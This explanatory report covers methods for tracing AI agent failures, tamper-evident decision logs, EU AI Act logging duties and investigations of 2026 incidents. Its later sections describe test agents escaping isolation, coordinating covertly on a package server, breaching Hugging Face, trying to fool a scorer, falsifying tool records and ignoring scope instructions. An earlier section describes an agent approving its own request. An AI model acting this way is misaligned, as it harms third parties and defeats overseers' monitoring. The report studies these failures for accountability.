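Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, dispense with labels. A model reads a failed run, chooses one step and proposes a replacement action. Their software then tests the replacement by counterfactual replay with the original agent. The score, which they call causal repair, is

causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

The second term is a placebo replay from the same step, and each term uses five continuations. The software discards or shortens free text in the replacement, so the model can't simply write the agent a set of instructions.

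The runs take place in OpsWorld, a simulated online retailer with customers, orders, refunds, policies and stock. The agent might have to compensate a customer for late deliveries without applying an outdated policy, confusing the customer with another of the same name or accepting a false claim in the complaint. In some tasks, part of the information, such as a handwritten delivery date, is in images.

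Canale and Soulis wanted failures that were unlikely to disappear on a rerun, so they kept a run only if the agent had failed the task in at least two of three attempts and succeeded in no more than one of five placebo replays. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps. They gave each one to 13 models and told them that the run had failed but not why.

Grok 4.7 had the highest score, a gain of 51.3 points over placebo (95 per cent interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, a gain of 32.3. GPT-6 Astra came eighth and Claude Fable 5.1 twelfth of the 13 models. The order means little, because no difference between two models was statistically significant after correction for all 78 pairwise comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their maximum reasoning effort, and Haiku 5.5 gained another 15.2 points when it ran at its maximum.

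In one run, the agent issued several refunds correctly but sent the customer an inadequate email at step 43. Nine models replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one in five for the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed step 42, raising a refund from 2.66 to 12.26. The agent then failed every time, although it had succeeded in three of five placebo replays from that step.

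When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures a second time, it chose the same step in only 74 per cent of them. An investigator who relies on a model's diagnosis of a single trace should at least have the model repeat it.

The last-step shortcut doesn't work here. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to correct the final step, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1. (Naagarajan and Streif found the 67 to 96 per cent range only on three of their own sets, though Canale and Soulis describe it as a result for existing benchmarks.) Scoring each model against the step the other models chose most often would have changed the ranking, with Astra first and Grok third.

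Canale and Soulis built OpsWorld so that they could restore it exactly, but real software is harder to restore. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), only 70 of 94 runs by coding agents replayed exactly.

### Explaining a failure and preventing one

Canale and Soulis also had five models supervise runs as they unfolded. They used the same 62 failures and added 25 runs that were going to succeed. Before each action that couldn't be undone, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor read the run so far and either let the action proceed or replaced it. It could intervene only once per run, and nobody told it how the run would end.

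Four of the five models had also diagnosed the failures afterwards. The gains over placebo on the 62 failing runs were as follows:

| Model | Diagnosis afterwards | Live supervision | Difference | False alarms in 25 good runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | −14.5 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | −4.2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | −1.6 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | +3.2 | 1 |
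| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not tested | 43.5 | – | 3 |

Sol was among the best at diagnosing failures afterwards but had the lowest score as a live supervisor. Its drop of 14.5 points (95 per cent interval 5 to 23) was the only statistically significant one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model with public weights, did about as well as the best supervisor.

Sol intervened in all 62 failing runs, and the other supervisors each intervened in at least 59. Sol differed in when and how it intervened. In 40 per cent of the runs, it intervened before the step it later named as the mistake. Four fifths of its interventions made the agent read something, such as an order or a document, compared with less than half for the other supervisors. After reading it, the agent could still make the same mistake a few steps later, when Sol had already used its only intervention.

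The restriction to irreversible actions doesn't explain the gap, since 90 per cent of Sol's later diagnoses named a step where it could also have intervened live. The gap may partly reflect how little Sol wrote at each decision, about 1,000 tokens compared with 6,000 to 9,000 for the two best supervisors.

An operator choosing a supervisor by its diagnoses would have picked Sol, which scored 13 points higher than Haiku, although Haiku did at least as well on live runs. Operators therefore have good reason to test supervisors on live runs before relying on them. The result is weaker evidence that skill at diagnosis and skill at live supervision generally differ, because the other three models showed no clear gap and 41 of the 62 failures came from a single agent in one simulated company. The word "explaining" also needs care, because only the correction affected the score, not the short diagnosis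 each model wrote with it. A model could have given a false explanation and still scored full marks.

### Finding the step and finding the constraint

The shop's investigator needs to find out what led the agent to make its mistake, and these benchmarks mostly don't test that. Suppose she decides that the agent should have asked staff to approve the refund instead of offering store credit. A reader that named step 8 of the trace, where the agent proposed the credit, would get full marks on Who&When. But the blocked refund, the wording of the error message and the written preference for credit could all have influenced that step, and naming the step doesn't show which of them did.

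ReplayRCA would reward a model for replacing the offer with a request for approval if that made the run succeed. The correction would work equally well whichever constraint had led the agent not to ask. Canale and Soulis make a related point about their score. If an agent skips the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, correcting either step may work, so the score doesn't show where the problem began.

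TraceElephant comes closest to the investigator's problem because its traces include each agent's instructions and configuration. But the reader has to name an agent and a step, not the sentence in the instructions that led to the mistake. An instruction also applies from the start of a run, where the reader of the Magentic-One traces did worst.

All these benchmarks also start from failures, but many of the interventions an investigator might ask about worked as intended. If the shop meant to refuse large cash refunds, the refund run succeeded and has no failed step to find.

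A direct test would use runs for which replay had already shown whether a constraint changed the outcome. Readers would see only the original traces and say which constraint, if any, made the difference. The test would need many runs in which a constraint visibly blocked something but the outcome would have been the same without it. Otherwise a reader could score well by always choosing the constraint that blocked something, much as the last-step rule scores well by always choosing the final step.

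## Records that outsiders can check and the law requires

Unlike the readers in those tests, the customer who disputes her refund can't assume that the log is genuine, because the shop wrote it, stores it and might have to pay if it supported her. A regulator who examines a bank's records has the same problem.

### A log of three entries

A tamper-evident log doesn't stop anyone from altering a record, but it lets a reader detect the alteration. Most designs use hashes like those that confirmed the restored snapshots in the replay tests. In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on the entry's content and on the hash before it:

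hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Here is the refund in three entries, with invented hashes of four characters (real ones are much longer):

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complaints agent proposes a cash refund of 450 | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | Refund rule, v9, blocks the refund | 7c1e | b204 |
| 3 | Complaints agent offers 450 in store credit | b204 | 39fa |

Suppose someone at the shop later edits entry 2 to read "Fraud classifier, v3, blocks the refund", so that the customer looks suspicious. An auditor who recomputes the hash of entry 2 gets 51d8, which doesn't match the stored b204. If the editor replaces the stored hash too, it no longer matches the previous hash recorded in entry 3, which is still b204.

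He can fix that too by recomputing entry 3. The chain is then consistent again but has a new final hash, so the auditor can detect the change only if she has a copy of the old final hash, 39fa. Deleting entry 3 is even easier, since the other two entries still form a valid chain.

A chain can't establish that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If a manager approved the refund by telephone and the software recorded "approval: none", the chain will preserve the error. It also can't establish that the log is complete. If an engineer issues a refund directly in the payment system, the log has no entry for it and no visible gap, because the chain connects only submitted entries.

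*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, a proposal from January 2026, includes a small prototype that chains its log entries in this way and leaves signatures optional. An auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has shortened the log, as the paper says, but only if she already knows the final hash or the number of entries.

### Storing the decision before the action

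A log can also be wrong without any tampering. If the shop's software pays a refund and crashes before it writes the entry, the money has moved and the log doesn't show it. Arslan (2026), in *Janus*, presents a system that reverses the order, so that the record of a decision has to be in permanent storage before the action may take effect. A refund that needs approval would go through these steps:

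1. The agent proposes a refund of 450, and Janus stores the proposal.
2. A gate (a rule check) finds no approval in the log, and Janus stores a request for one.
3. A manager answers, and Janus stores her answer together with the proposal it refers to.
4. The gate decides again, and Janus stores the verdict with its inputs and the policy version.
5. Janus releases the payment request.

The gate uses only information in the log, so an auditor with a copy can recompute every verdict without rerunning the language model. Janus signs batches of log entries with a private key, and the auditor checks the signatures with the matching public key.

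Janus can enforce this order only if tool calls go through its proxy, which holds each call until the verdict is in the log. Developers can instead build Janus into the agent's own software, but then Janus only returns a verdict and cannot stop the software from ignoring a refusal. If the software made a payment that Janus had refused, the log would show the refusal, and only the payment system's records would show that the money was sent.

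Arslan tested the design by killing the program that coordinates the work at every step of 14 scenarios, 144 times in one configuration and 81 times in another. The work always resumed and reached the same outcome as an uninterrupted run. In a longer test, he killed the log writer 81,033 times over 72 hours and found no integrity violations. Verifying a log of 100 million events took just over four minutes on a laptop.

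The added delay per checked step was typically 5 to 13 milliseconds under light load. With 256 steps in progress at once, it was 66 milliseconds, well over Arslan's 25-millisecond limit. The true delays may be longer, because the virtual disk in these tests may have confirmed writes before completing them.

### Loans over the limit

Arslan also tested Janus with a real language model on 50 invented loan applications. The model read each application, extracted the amount and recommended approval or refusal. A separate program with fixed rules then compared the extracted amount with a limit of €5,000. An agent without Janus received the same recorded model outputs and paid whenever the model recommended approval.

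| Condition | Loans over the limit approved | Paid by the plain agent | Paid with Janus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions include the limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the rules outside the model include the limit | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| A program that approves everything replaces the model's recommendation | 20 | 20 | 0 |

With the limit in its instructions, the model refused all the applications over the limit by itself, and Janus had nothing to stop. Without it, the model approved six, three of which contained no attempt at manipulation. (In an earlier run it approved three, but Arslan had accidentally also removed the statement that amounts were in cents, which led the model to refuse many ordinary loans.)

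Both agents acted on identical model outputs, so the comparison shows what would have happened without the gates. Arslan acknowledges that a plain agent with the same three-line check on the amount would also have paid none of these loans, so the test doesn't show that the task needed Janus. Beyond that check, Janus added a record of each refusal, with its inputs, that an outsider can recompute.

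The gates rely on the amount the model extracts, which can be wrong. One application asked for €40,000 but contained an instruction to output €4,000, and the model followed it. In the run that approved everything, Janus paid the €4,000. Its log of that payment would pass every check, even though the extracted amount was not what the applicant requested.

### An approval that moved to another amount

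While designing these experiments, Arslan found a serious flaw in Janus, which had passed all its own checks. If a person was asked to approve an amount of 100, the agent could change its proposal to 1,000,000 before the person answered, and Janus would apply the approval to the new amount. This happened because Janus tied the approval to the attempt at a step rather than to the proposal, much like the shop policy that would accept one approval for any later refund.

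The auditing program found nothing wrong because it recomputed each verdict from that verdict's own inputs, and each was correct in isolation. An auditor had to compare the amount in the question with the amount in the final verdict to notice the problem.

Arslan fixed the flaw and then found five ways around the fix. In a later outside review of the paper, under the strictest settings it describes, the agent answered a request meant for a person and signed the answer with its own key. Janus accepted the answer, and the audit did not flag it. Arslan has since closed these holes too and, to his credit, reports them in the paper. They suggest that a signed log needs hostile testing before anyone treats a successful audit as proof of proper approval.

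Janus doesn't check the model version and sampling settings that the agent reports. It runs on a single machine, and only Arslan has deployed it. All the results with a real model come from the configuration that relies on the agent's software to obey a refusal.

Arslan also compared Janus with 14 other systems, based on their papers. Several store a decision before the action, and several keep signed logs. He found none that combined both with offline recomputation of every decision and tests that kill the log-writing process. NovaFabric, one of the 14, lets the agent act before the decision is recorded, on the principle that recording "must never stall or fail the agent". If the log fails, NovaFabric loses evidence, whereas Janus holds up the action. A shop can probably tolerate a delayed refund, but a hospital might reasonably prefer an unlogged alarm to a blocked one.

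### Trails across a model's life

Janus could show that version 9 of the refund rule blocked the payment, but not why, months earlier, a manager had set the limit at 200. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* describes a log that covers this longer history, including the choice of training data and base model, testing, release, later changes and any incidents.

People's decisions have their own entries in the log. An approval might authorise a new version, a risk waiver might permit an exception for a limited time, and an attestation might state that someone has completed an evaluation. Each entry records the person responsible, the reasons, the scope and any supporting documents. An industry could then require an approval entry before any release, and an outsider could check the log for releases without one.

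Several organisations usually share responsibility for a system and may not want to exchange raw logs. The paper suggests exchanging signed pointers instead, each containing a reference to a log entry, the hashes of the relevant files and a few harmless details. If the shop's supplier sent one for every model update, the shop could later prove which update it had received without seeing the supplier's training records.

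Janus delays an action until its entry is in storage, but this trail doesn't. The two would work well together if they used the same version numbers, because the investigator could then trace the blocked payment to version 9 of the rule, and then to the manager who approved it. The paper states that a trail establishes the order of events, but not that one caused another.

### An auditor who does not trust the operator

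A signature shows that whoever holds the key signed the log. If the shop holds the key, it can rewrite the log and sign it again, or keep two versions and show each auditor the one that suits the shop better. Arslan lists this among the things Janus can't detect.

The usual remedy is to give the latest hash to someone independent at regular intervals. If the shop sends the hash to a public register every hour, it can't rewrite anything older than the last hash sent without contradicting the register. Arslan has designed such a scheme for Janus but hasn't built it. He notes that another system, Agent Flight Recorder, uses a public blockchain for this.

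Hardware attestation would give the auditor evidence about the software that wrote the log. The processor computes a hash of the program it loads and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The auditor compares this hash with that of the published policy engine to tell whether the shop ran an altered copy. If the log's signing key exists only inside the attested program, the shop's staff can't use it to sign a different log.

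They could still feed the program false information or make a payment from another machine. They might also restore an old copy of the log, so the auditor still needs the outside register. She also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever reviewed the program's code.

Attestation could be especially useful for detecting hidden changes by a model supplier. When Anthropic planned to degrade some of Claude Fable 5's answers without notice, customers could not tell whether the weights served under that name had changed. A signed hash of the weights and the surrounding software could, in principle, reveal such a change. But the supplier would have to commit to the expected hashes in advance, and an independent reviewer would have to read the software, since a hidden safeguard could be part of the attested program.

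### The duties in the EU AI Act

The logging and oversight duties in the European Union's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, and the Act doesn't require hash chains, attestation or anything like Janus. High-risk systems are mainly those used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness or choosing between job applicants, and certain systems in products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I. An agent that issues refunds for coffee machines probably isn't high-risk, but a lending desk like Arslan's would be if it assessed real people.

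The Act calls the company that develops a system and puts it on the market the provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Five articles matter most here:

- Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the aim is an appropriate level of traceability. The logs have to help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by both provider and deployer.
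- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively during use. They must be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.
- Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise.
- Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers, who must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
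- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a system in Annex III has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. In the wording that the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces, the explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

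The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates but not the text of these five articles. Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. Many papers still give August 2026 as the date for all of these requirements.

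Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption could matter a great deal for agents, whose instructions and models change often. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether a new model version from a supplier counts as a significant design change.

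It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The European Commission's *Article 86* page shows that it belongs to Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so its formal date still seems to be 2 August 2026. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), had also given that date in a manual for consumers. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, and the exemption for older systems refers to the whole Act. A bank could therefore argue that nobody can use the Article 86 right against its current system yet. The wording gives that argument some support, but it seems odd to leave a right in force that nobody can use.

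### What the duties would give an investigator

Suppose the Act applies in full and a bank's lending agent refuses an application. The duties would help with the investigator's three questions to very different degrees:

| Duty | What was applied | Whether it changed the outcome | Why the system acted as it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging (12) | Partly | No | No |
| Human oversight (14) | Little, unless the bank also logs each intervention | No | Partly, if staff can interpret the output |
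| Keeping logs (19 and 26) | As much as the logs contain | Only by preserving inputs for a replay | No |
| Explanation (86) | Partly, through the system's role | Perhaps | Partly, through the main elements of the decision |

Article 12 states what the logs are for but, for most systems, does not list the fields they must contain. A bank might log each refusal and its time but not the rules that let the application through. The bank only has to keep logs under its control, so it may be unable to get a safety classifier's score that stays with the model's supplier. The amended Article 25 could help, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply.

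*Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a user's post on a European Commission discussion platform, argues that effective oversight of an agent requires a recorded decision for every consequential action. Its example is an agent that could leak data by combining its permissions to read, export and delete data. Another user, Remy Wehrung, replied that the more basic question is why anyone gave the agent those permissions together. Henri Sirkkavaara, who defended the post and promotes a tool of this kind, answered that without evidence from the run, outsiders would have to trust the deployer's account of how the design worked.

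Both kinds of evidence are useful, and the refund investigator wanted both. But the Act doesn't clearly require a decision record for each action. Article 14 is mainly about how providers design a system, and Article 12 doesn't mention tamper-evident logs, although the post treats them as a practical requirement of that article. Other laws may go further. Arslan points out that the EU's financial rules call for protecting logs against tampering and deletion.

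Article 86 comes closest to requiring an explanation of a decision's cause and the reason for it. The bank might explain that the agent recommended refusal because of high debts and that a loan officer accepted the recommendation. That covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the applicant may still not learn whether the officer would have refused her without the recommendation. The stated reason could also be false if the bank took it from the agent's own account. The article doesn't explicitly require a replay or any other test of the explanation, though courts may yet decide that an untested one isn't "meaningful".

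### Logging standards

Technical standards could turn Article 12's purposes into a list of fields to log. Two relevant standards were in draft in 2025: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European one on logging, transparency and human oversight. A company that follows a European standard is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act, but only after the Commission has published a reference to that standard in the EU's Official Journal.

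The European Union cited the delay in standards as one of the main reasons for postponing the duties. After the Omnibus took effect in July 2026, the law firm Cobalt described the harmonised standards and the Commission's guidelines as still in development. *Article 14 at runtime* criticises the work on standards for concentrating on models and neglecting individual actions, but this is the impression of one user, who asks for corrections.

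Until the standards are final, a bank that builds a log has to decide for itself which fields to include. It is safer to start from the rules the bank will need to check, as "Auditable Agents" implies, than to log whatever its software produces.

### Keeping records and deleting them

Keeping logs for only six months can be too short, because an applicant may not suspect that something was wrong with a refusal until a year later, when the bank may have lawfully deleted the log. Keeping every log for ten years would help her, but it would also preserve the incomes, debts and messages of every other applicant. EU data protection law generally lets organisations keep personal data only for as long as they need it, and the Omnibus confirms that this law still applies alongside the AI Act.

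Model suppliers may keep their copies for much less time. Anthropic required everyone who used Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this was too long for ARC Prize, which runs tests of abstract reasoning and declined to expose its private questions. The refund investigator might still find the records already deleted, since the customer complained a month after the event. OpenAI retains no content for some customers. A deployer that expects complaints therefore has to store its own copy of what the model read and wrote.

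Tamper-evident logs make deletion harder, because removing an old entry breaks the chain. The life-cycle proposal would keep only hashes and redacted summaries in the trail and store the full text separately under stricter access, so the text could be deleted without breaking the chain. Short text, such as a refund amount, is easy to recover from its hash by trying every possibility, so the software should add a random value before hashing and delete that value together with the text.

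Janus can encrypt a person's data under a separate key and destroy the key when the data must be erased. Arslan hasn't yet built a way to dispose of whole entries once they expire.

After such a deletion, an auditor can confirm that an entry existed, but not what it contained. A shop might therefore delete conversations after six months and keep the decision records for several years. Its investigator could still show that version 9 of the rule blocked a refund of 450, but she couldn't rerun the agent or read the reasons it gave. But if the shop had run its replays soon after the block, it could keep the resulting counts, which contain almost no personal data.

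## What investigators could reconstruct in the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some found that they could leave messages on an internal server that supplied software packages, and they used these messages to coordinate the attack.

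Two reports came out on 26 August 2026. One was OpenAI's own technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, was by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It describes what they found in records that OpenAI let them read on its premises.

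### From the attack to the attribution

According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events after detecting the intrusion. It concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible but couldn't identify the model. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, after reporting it to law enforcement. OpenAI announced that its models were responsible five days after the disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

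OpenAI didn't know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July one of its monitoring tools flagged unusual activity in its research environment, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and told Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and its investigators had also found the same account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

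The attribution therefore depended on comparing two companies' records, and on some luck. The alert of 19 July concerned the agents' activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says this later activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but without it the company might have taken much longer to investigate.

OpenAI dates the first leak of data from a Hugging Face server to 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Its alert came more than eight days later, at 12:03 on 19 July. Nian and colleagues measure detection delay only up to the point when the record is sufficient to establish a violation. Their measure would probably give a much shorter delay, because the agents discussed the attack on the message board and in their chains of thought as they carried it out. OpenAI had stored most of the evidence it needed about a week before anyone connected that evidence with Hugging Face.

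### The earlier alerts

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this behaviour weeks before:

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no intervention |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network during an ExploitGym run, and using the package server as a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
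| 5 July | After an outage, signs that agents had gained administrator control of the package server | Took the server offline and rebuilt it with new restrictions; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity linked to another ExploitGym run | Began stopping the runs within six hours |

The monitoring tool worked as intended on 27 June. Staff read its alert and correctly identified the run, but someone then decided to let it continue. OpenAI doesn't say why. A decision record for that day would have needed to include the decision-maker's name, what they had read and why they thought the run could continue.

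OpenAI also says that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed or how significant the agents' communication was. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier, but the finding had apparently not reached those leaders. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

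OpenAI's account is the only detailed one for these weeks. The agreed scope of the outside investigation excluded the company's response, and Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the package server that did not contain the old messages.

### How complete the records were

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought and a copy of the message board. The copy contained about 1.2 million entries, mostly file fragments, which they pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files.

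The investigators didn't have most of the transcripts at first. OpenAI gave them about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check this set, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of the 15 messages that concerned Hugging Face. OpenAI traced six of the 15 in a more thorough search, and its own larger test suggested that the set covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

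OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. The investigators repeated their test and found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages, and a likely author for six more. They estimate that the agents in their final set wrote well over 95 per cent of the messages. Parts of many transcripts are missing, so they estimate that the transcripts capture a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board.

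A hash chain could not have revealed the gap in the first set because it protects only submitted entries. The sampling test worked because the package server and the agents' software had each kept a record, which investigators could compare.

The transcripts also lacked the time of each action, which even the ten-row refund trace includes. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they hid a known time and estimated it from its neighbours, the median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The estimates are good enough to order the main events, but they could mislead someone trying to work out which of two agents acted first.

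### Tracing influence across many agents

About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95 per cent were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

These agents had no shared trace identifiers like those that connect officially delegated work. They posted under names they had chosen, and any agent could use any name. On 13 July, one admitted that it had accidentally posted as another. A few then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and by the end of that day 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages.

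Wijk and colleagues reconstructed the connections by matching the point where one agent wrote a message with the points where others read it. They found that each name usually referred to a single agent, and that a few agents coordinated many others. One of these coordinators sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work traceable to it, sometimes through intermediaries.

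This is probably the best public example of tracing across many agents, and it shows who told whom to do what. It is harder to say whether an agent would have acted differently without the message, because most agents had several reasons to act and could see what hundreds of others were doing.

The investigators had over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which was too much to read themselves. They delegated most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, with about $400,000 worth of usage that OpenAI provided for free. The figure of 700 attackers therefore comes from classification by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack.

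The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes in its analysis. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they say they might not have noticed if it had.

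### The evidence about motive

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in the attack were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Early accounts instead described the attack as a search for answers. Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's findings, reported that the agents were looking in the company's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's August report also describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions.

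Their most direct evidence comes from 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Analysis agents read the transcripts and tagged every motive they found:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
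| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysis agents had to choose one primary motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records of other attempts for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. They also warn that the two motives were often hard to separate, since an agent might want records of other attempts in order to learn about the scorer. The table alone is therefore fairly weak evidence against the earlier accounts.

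The agents' existing knowledge is stronger evidence. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to derive the correct answer to any of their tasks, so stealing answers would have gained them little. They did not submit these answers because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would examine their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way.

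They were wrong, because OpenAI had not implemented that check. An agent could have submitted its derived answer and received full marks. Instead, belief in the check seems to have diverted hundreds of agents into days of research on how to deceive it. Because the check never ran, no decision record could have an entry for it. The investigators learned of its influence only because the agents wrote about it constantly, in their reasoning and to one another. Reasoning text can be unfaithful, but the agents' behaviour fits what they wrote, since they built elaborate tools for faking evidence that only a reader of transcripts would examine.

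OpenAI also points to tasks that may have been impossible. Its version of the test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board, and many agents gave the impossibility of their task as a reason for cheating. But neither report describes a replay in which the same agents received solvable tasks. The outside investigators couldn't run one because OpenAI had locked away the research model after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

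### Records that the agents tried to change

The agents also experimented with falsifying their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of their set, in which the recorded result of a tool call was not genuine. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, and the transcripts showed the agents preparing them. Their search missed some known cases, so the true number is probably higher.

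OpenAI's report appears to contradict this, stating that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors received a different record from the one given to the investigators, but neither report explains the discrepancy. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report before they published theirs.

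The message board raises a similar problem, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the machines that ran it. Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that agents altered the messages in a way that matters, but they think it unlikely because the attempts they saw had failed and the agents had little to gain. If an independent party had held regular hashes of the messages, investigators could have checked whether those from the days of the attack were still intact.

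OpenAI also limited what the public could learn from the outside report. It set the period under investigation, could remove any non-public information, and allowed at most 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also acknowledge that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders in influenced some of their judgements during drafting.

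### Which constraints were active and which ended the attack

The two reports permit a fairly good answer for most of the constraints:

| Constraint | State during the tests | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | Active | Agents often recognised that the attack was out of scope, but very rarely stopped |
| Network isolation | Active | It refused at least one direct connection, but agents reached the internet another way |
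| Classifiers for cyber requests | Deliberately off | Wijk and colleagues think they would probably have blocked many of the actions, but did not test this |
| Production instructions and automatic review of actions | Absent | OpenAI later tested both and reports large benefits |
| Hugging Face's control of its own systems | Tightened on 13 July | Agents found that their credentials no longer worked |

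One agent reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." It plainly understood the constraint, but the instructions still failed. A log that recorded only whether the instruction was present would have been reassuring but useless for detecting this failure.

The cut-off on 13 July is the easiest intervention to trace. Hugging Face revoked the access, and the agents' transcripts contain the errors that followed. One agent reported to the board that its credential was now invalid.

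A larger change had come earlier, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when many of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended their runs, because the agents hadn't been discussing a shared deadline, but they don't know what it was. OpenAI's timeline has no entry for it. The cause may have been a deliberate intervention, an automatic limit or a fault, and the published records don't show which. Activity on the board fell sharply afterwards, though the agents' failure to find anything useful about the scorer may also have contributed. The remaining agents carried on, and OpenAI dates some of the most serious thefts of data to the next 24 hours.

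By contrast, the transcripts fully document one much smaller intervention. An agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. A second agent vetoed the email, saying it would be social engineering, and the first agent wrote that it would therefore not send it. But the constraint came from another agent, not from anything OpenAI had put in place.

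### The Medicare access and Anthropic's disclosure

Other incidents took longer to come to light. OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access and 10 to 40 days after learning of it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI informed the other company on the day it made the connection.

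Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had been responsible for breaches dating back to April, though it may have known about them for part of the roughly three months in between. Hugging Face had detected its intruder independently and kept its own evidence, which made it possible to check OpenAI's account. That isn't possible when the developer's disclosure is the only source.

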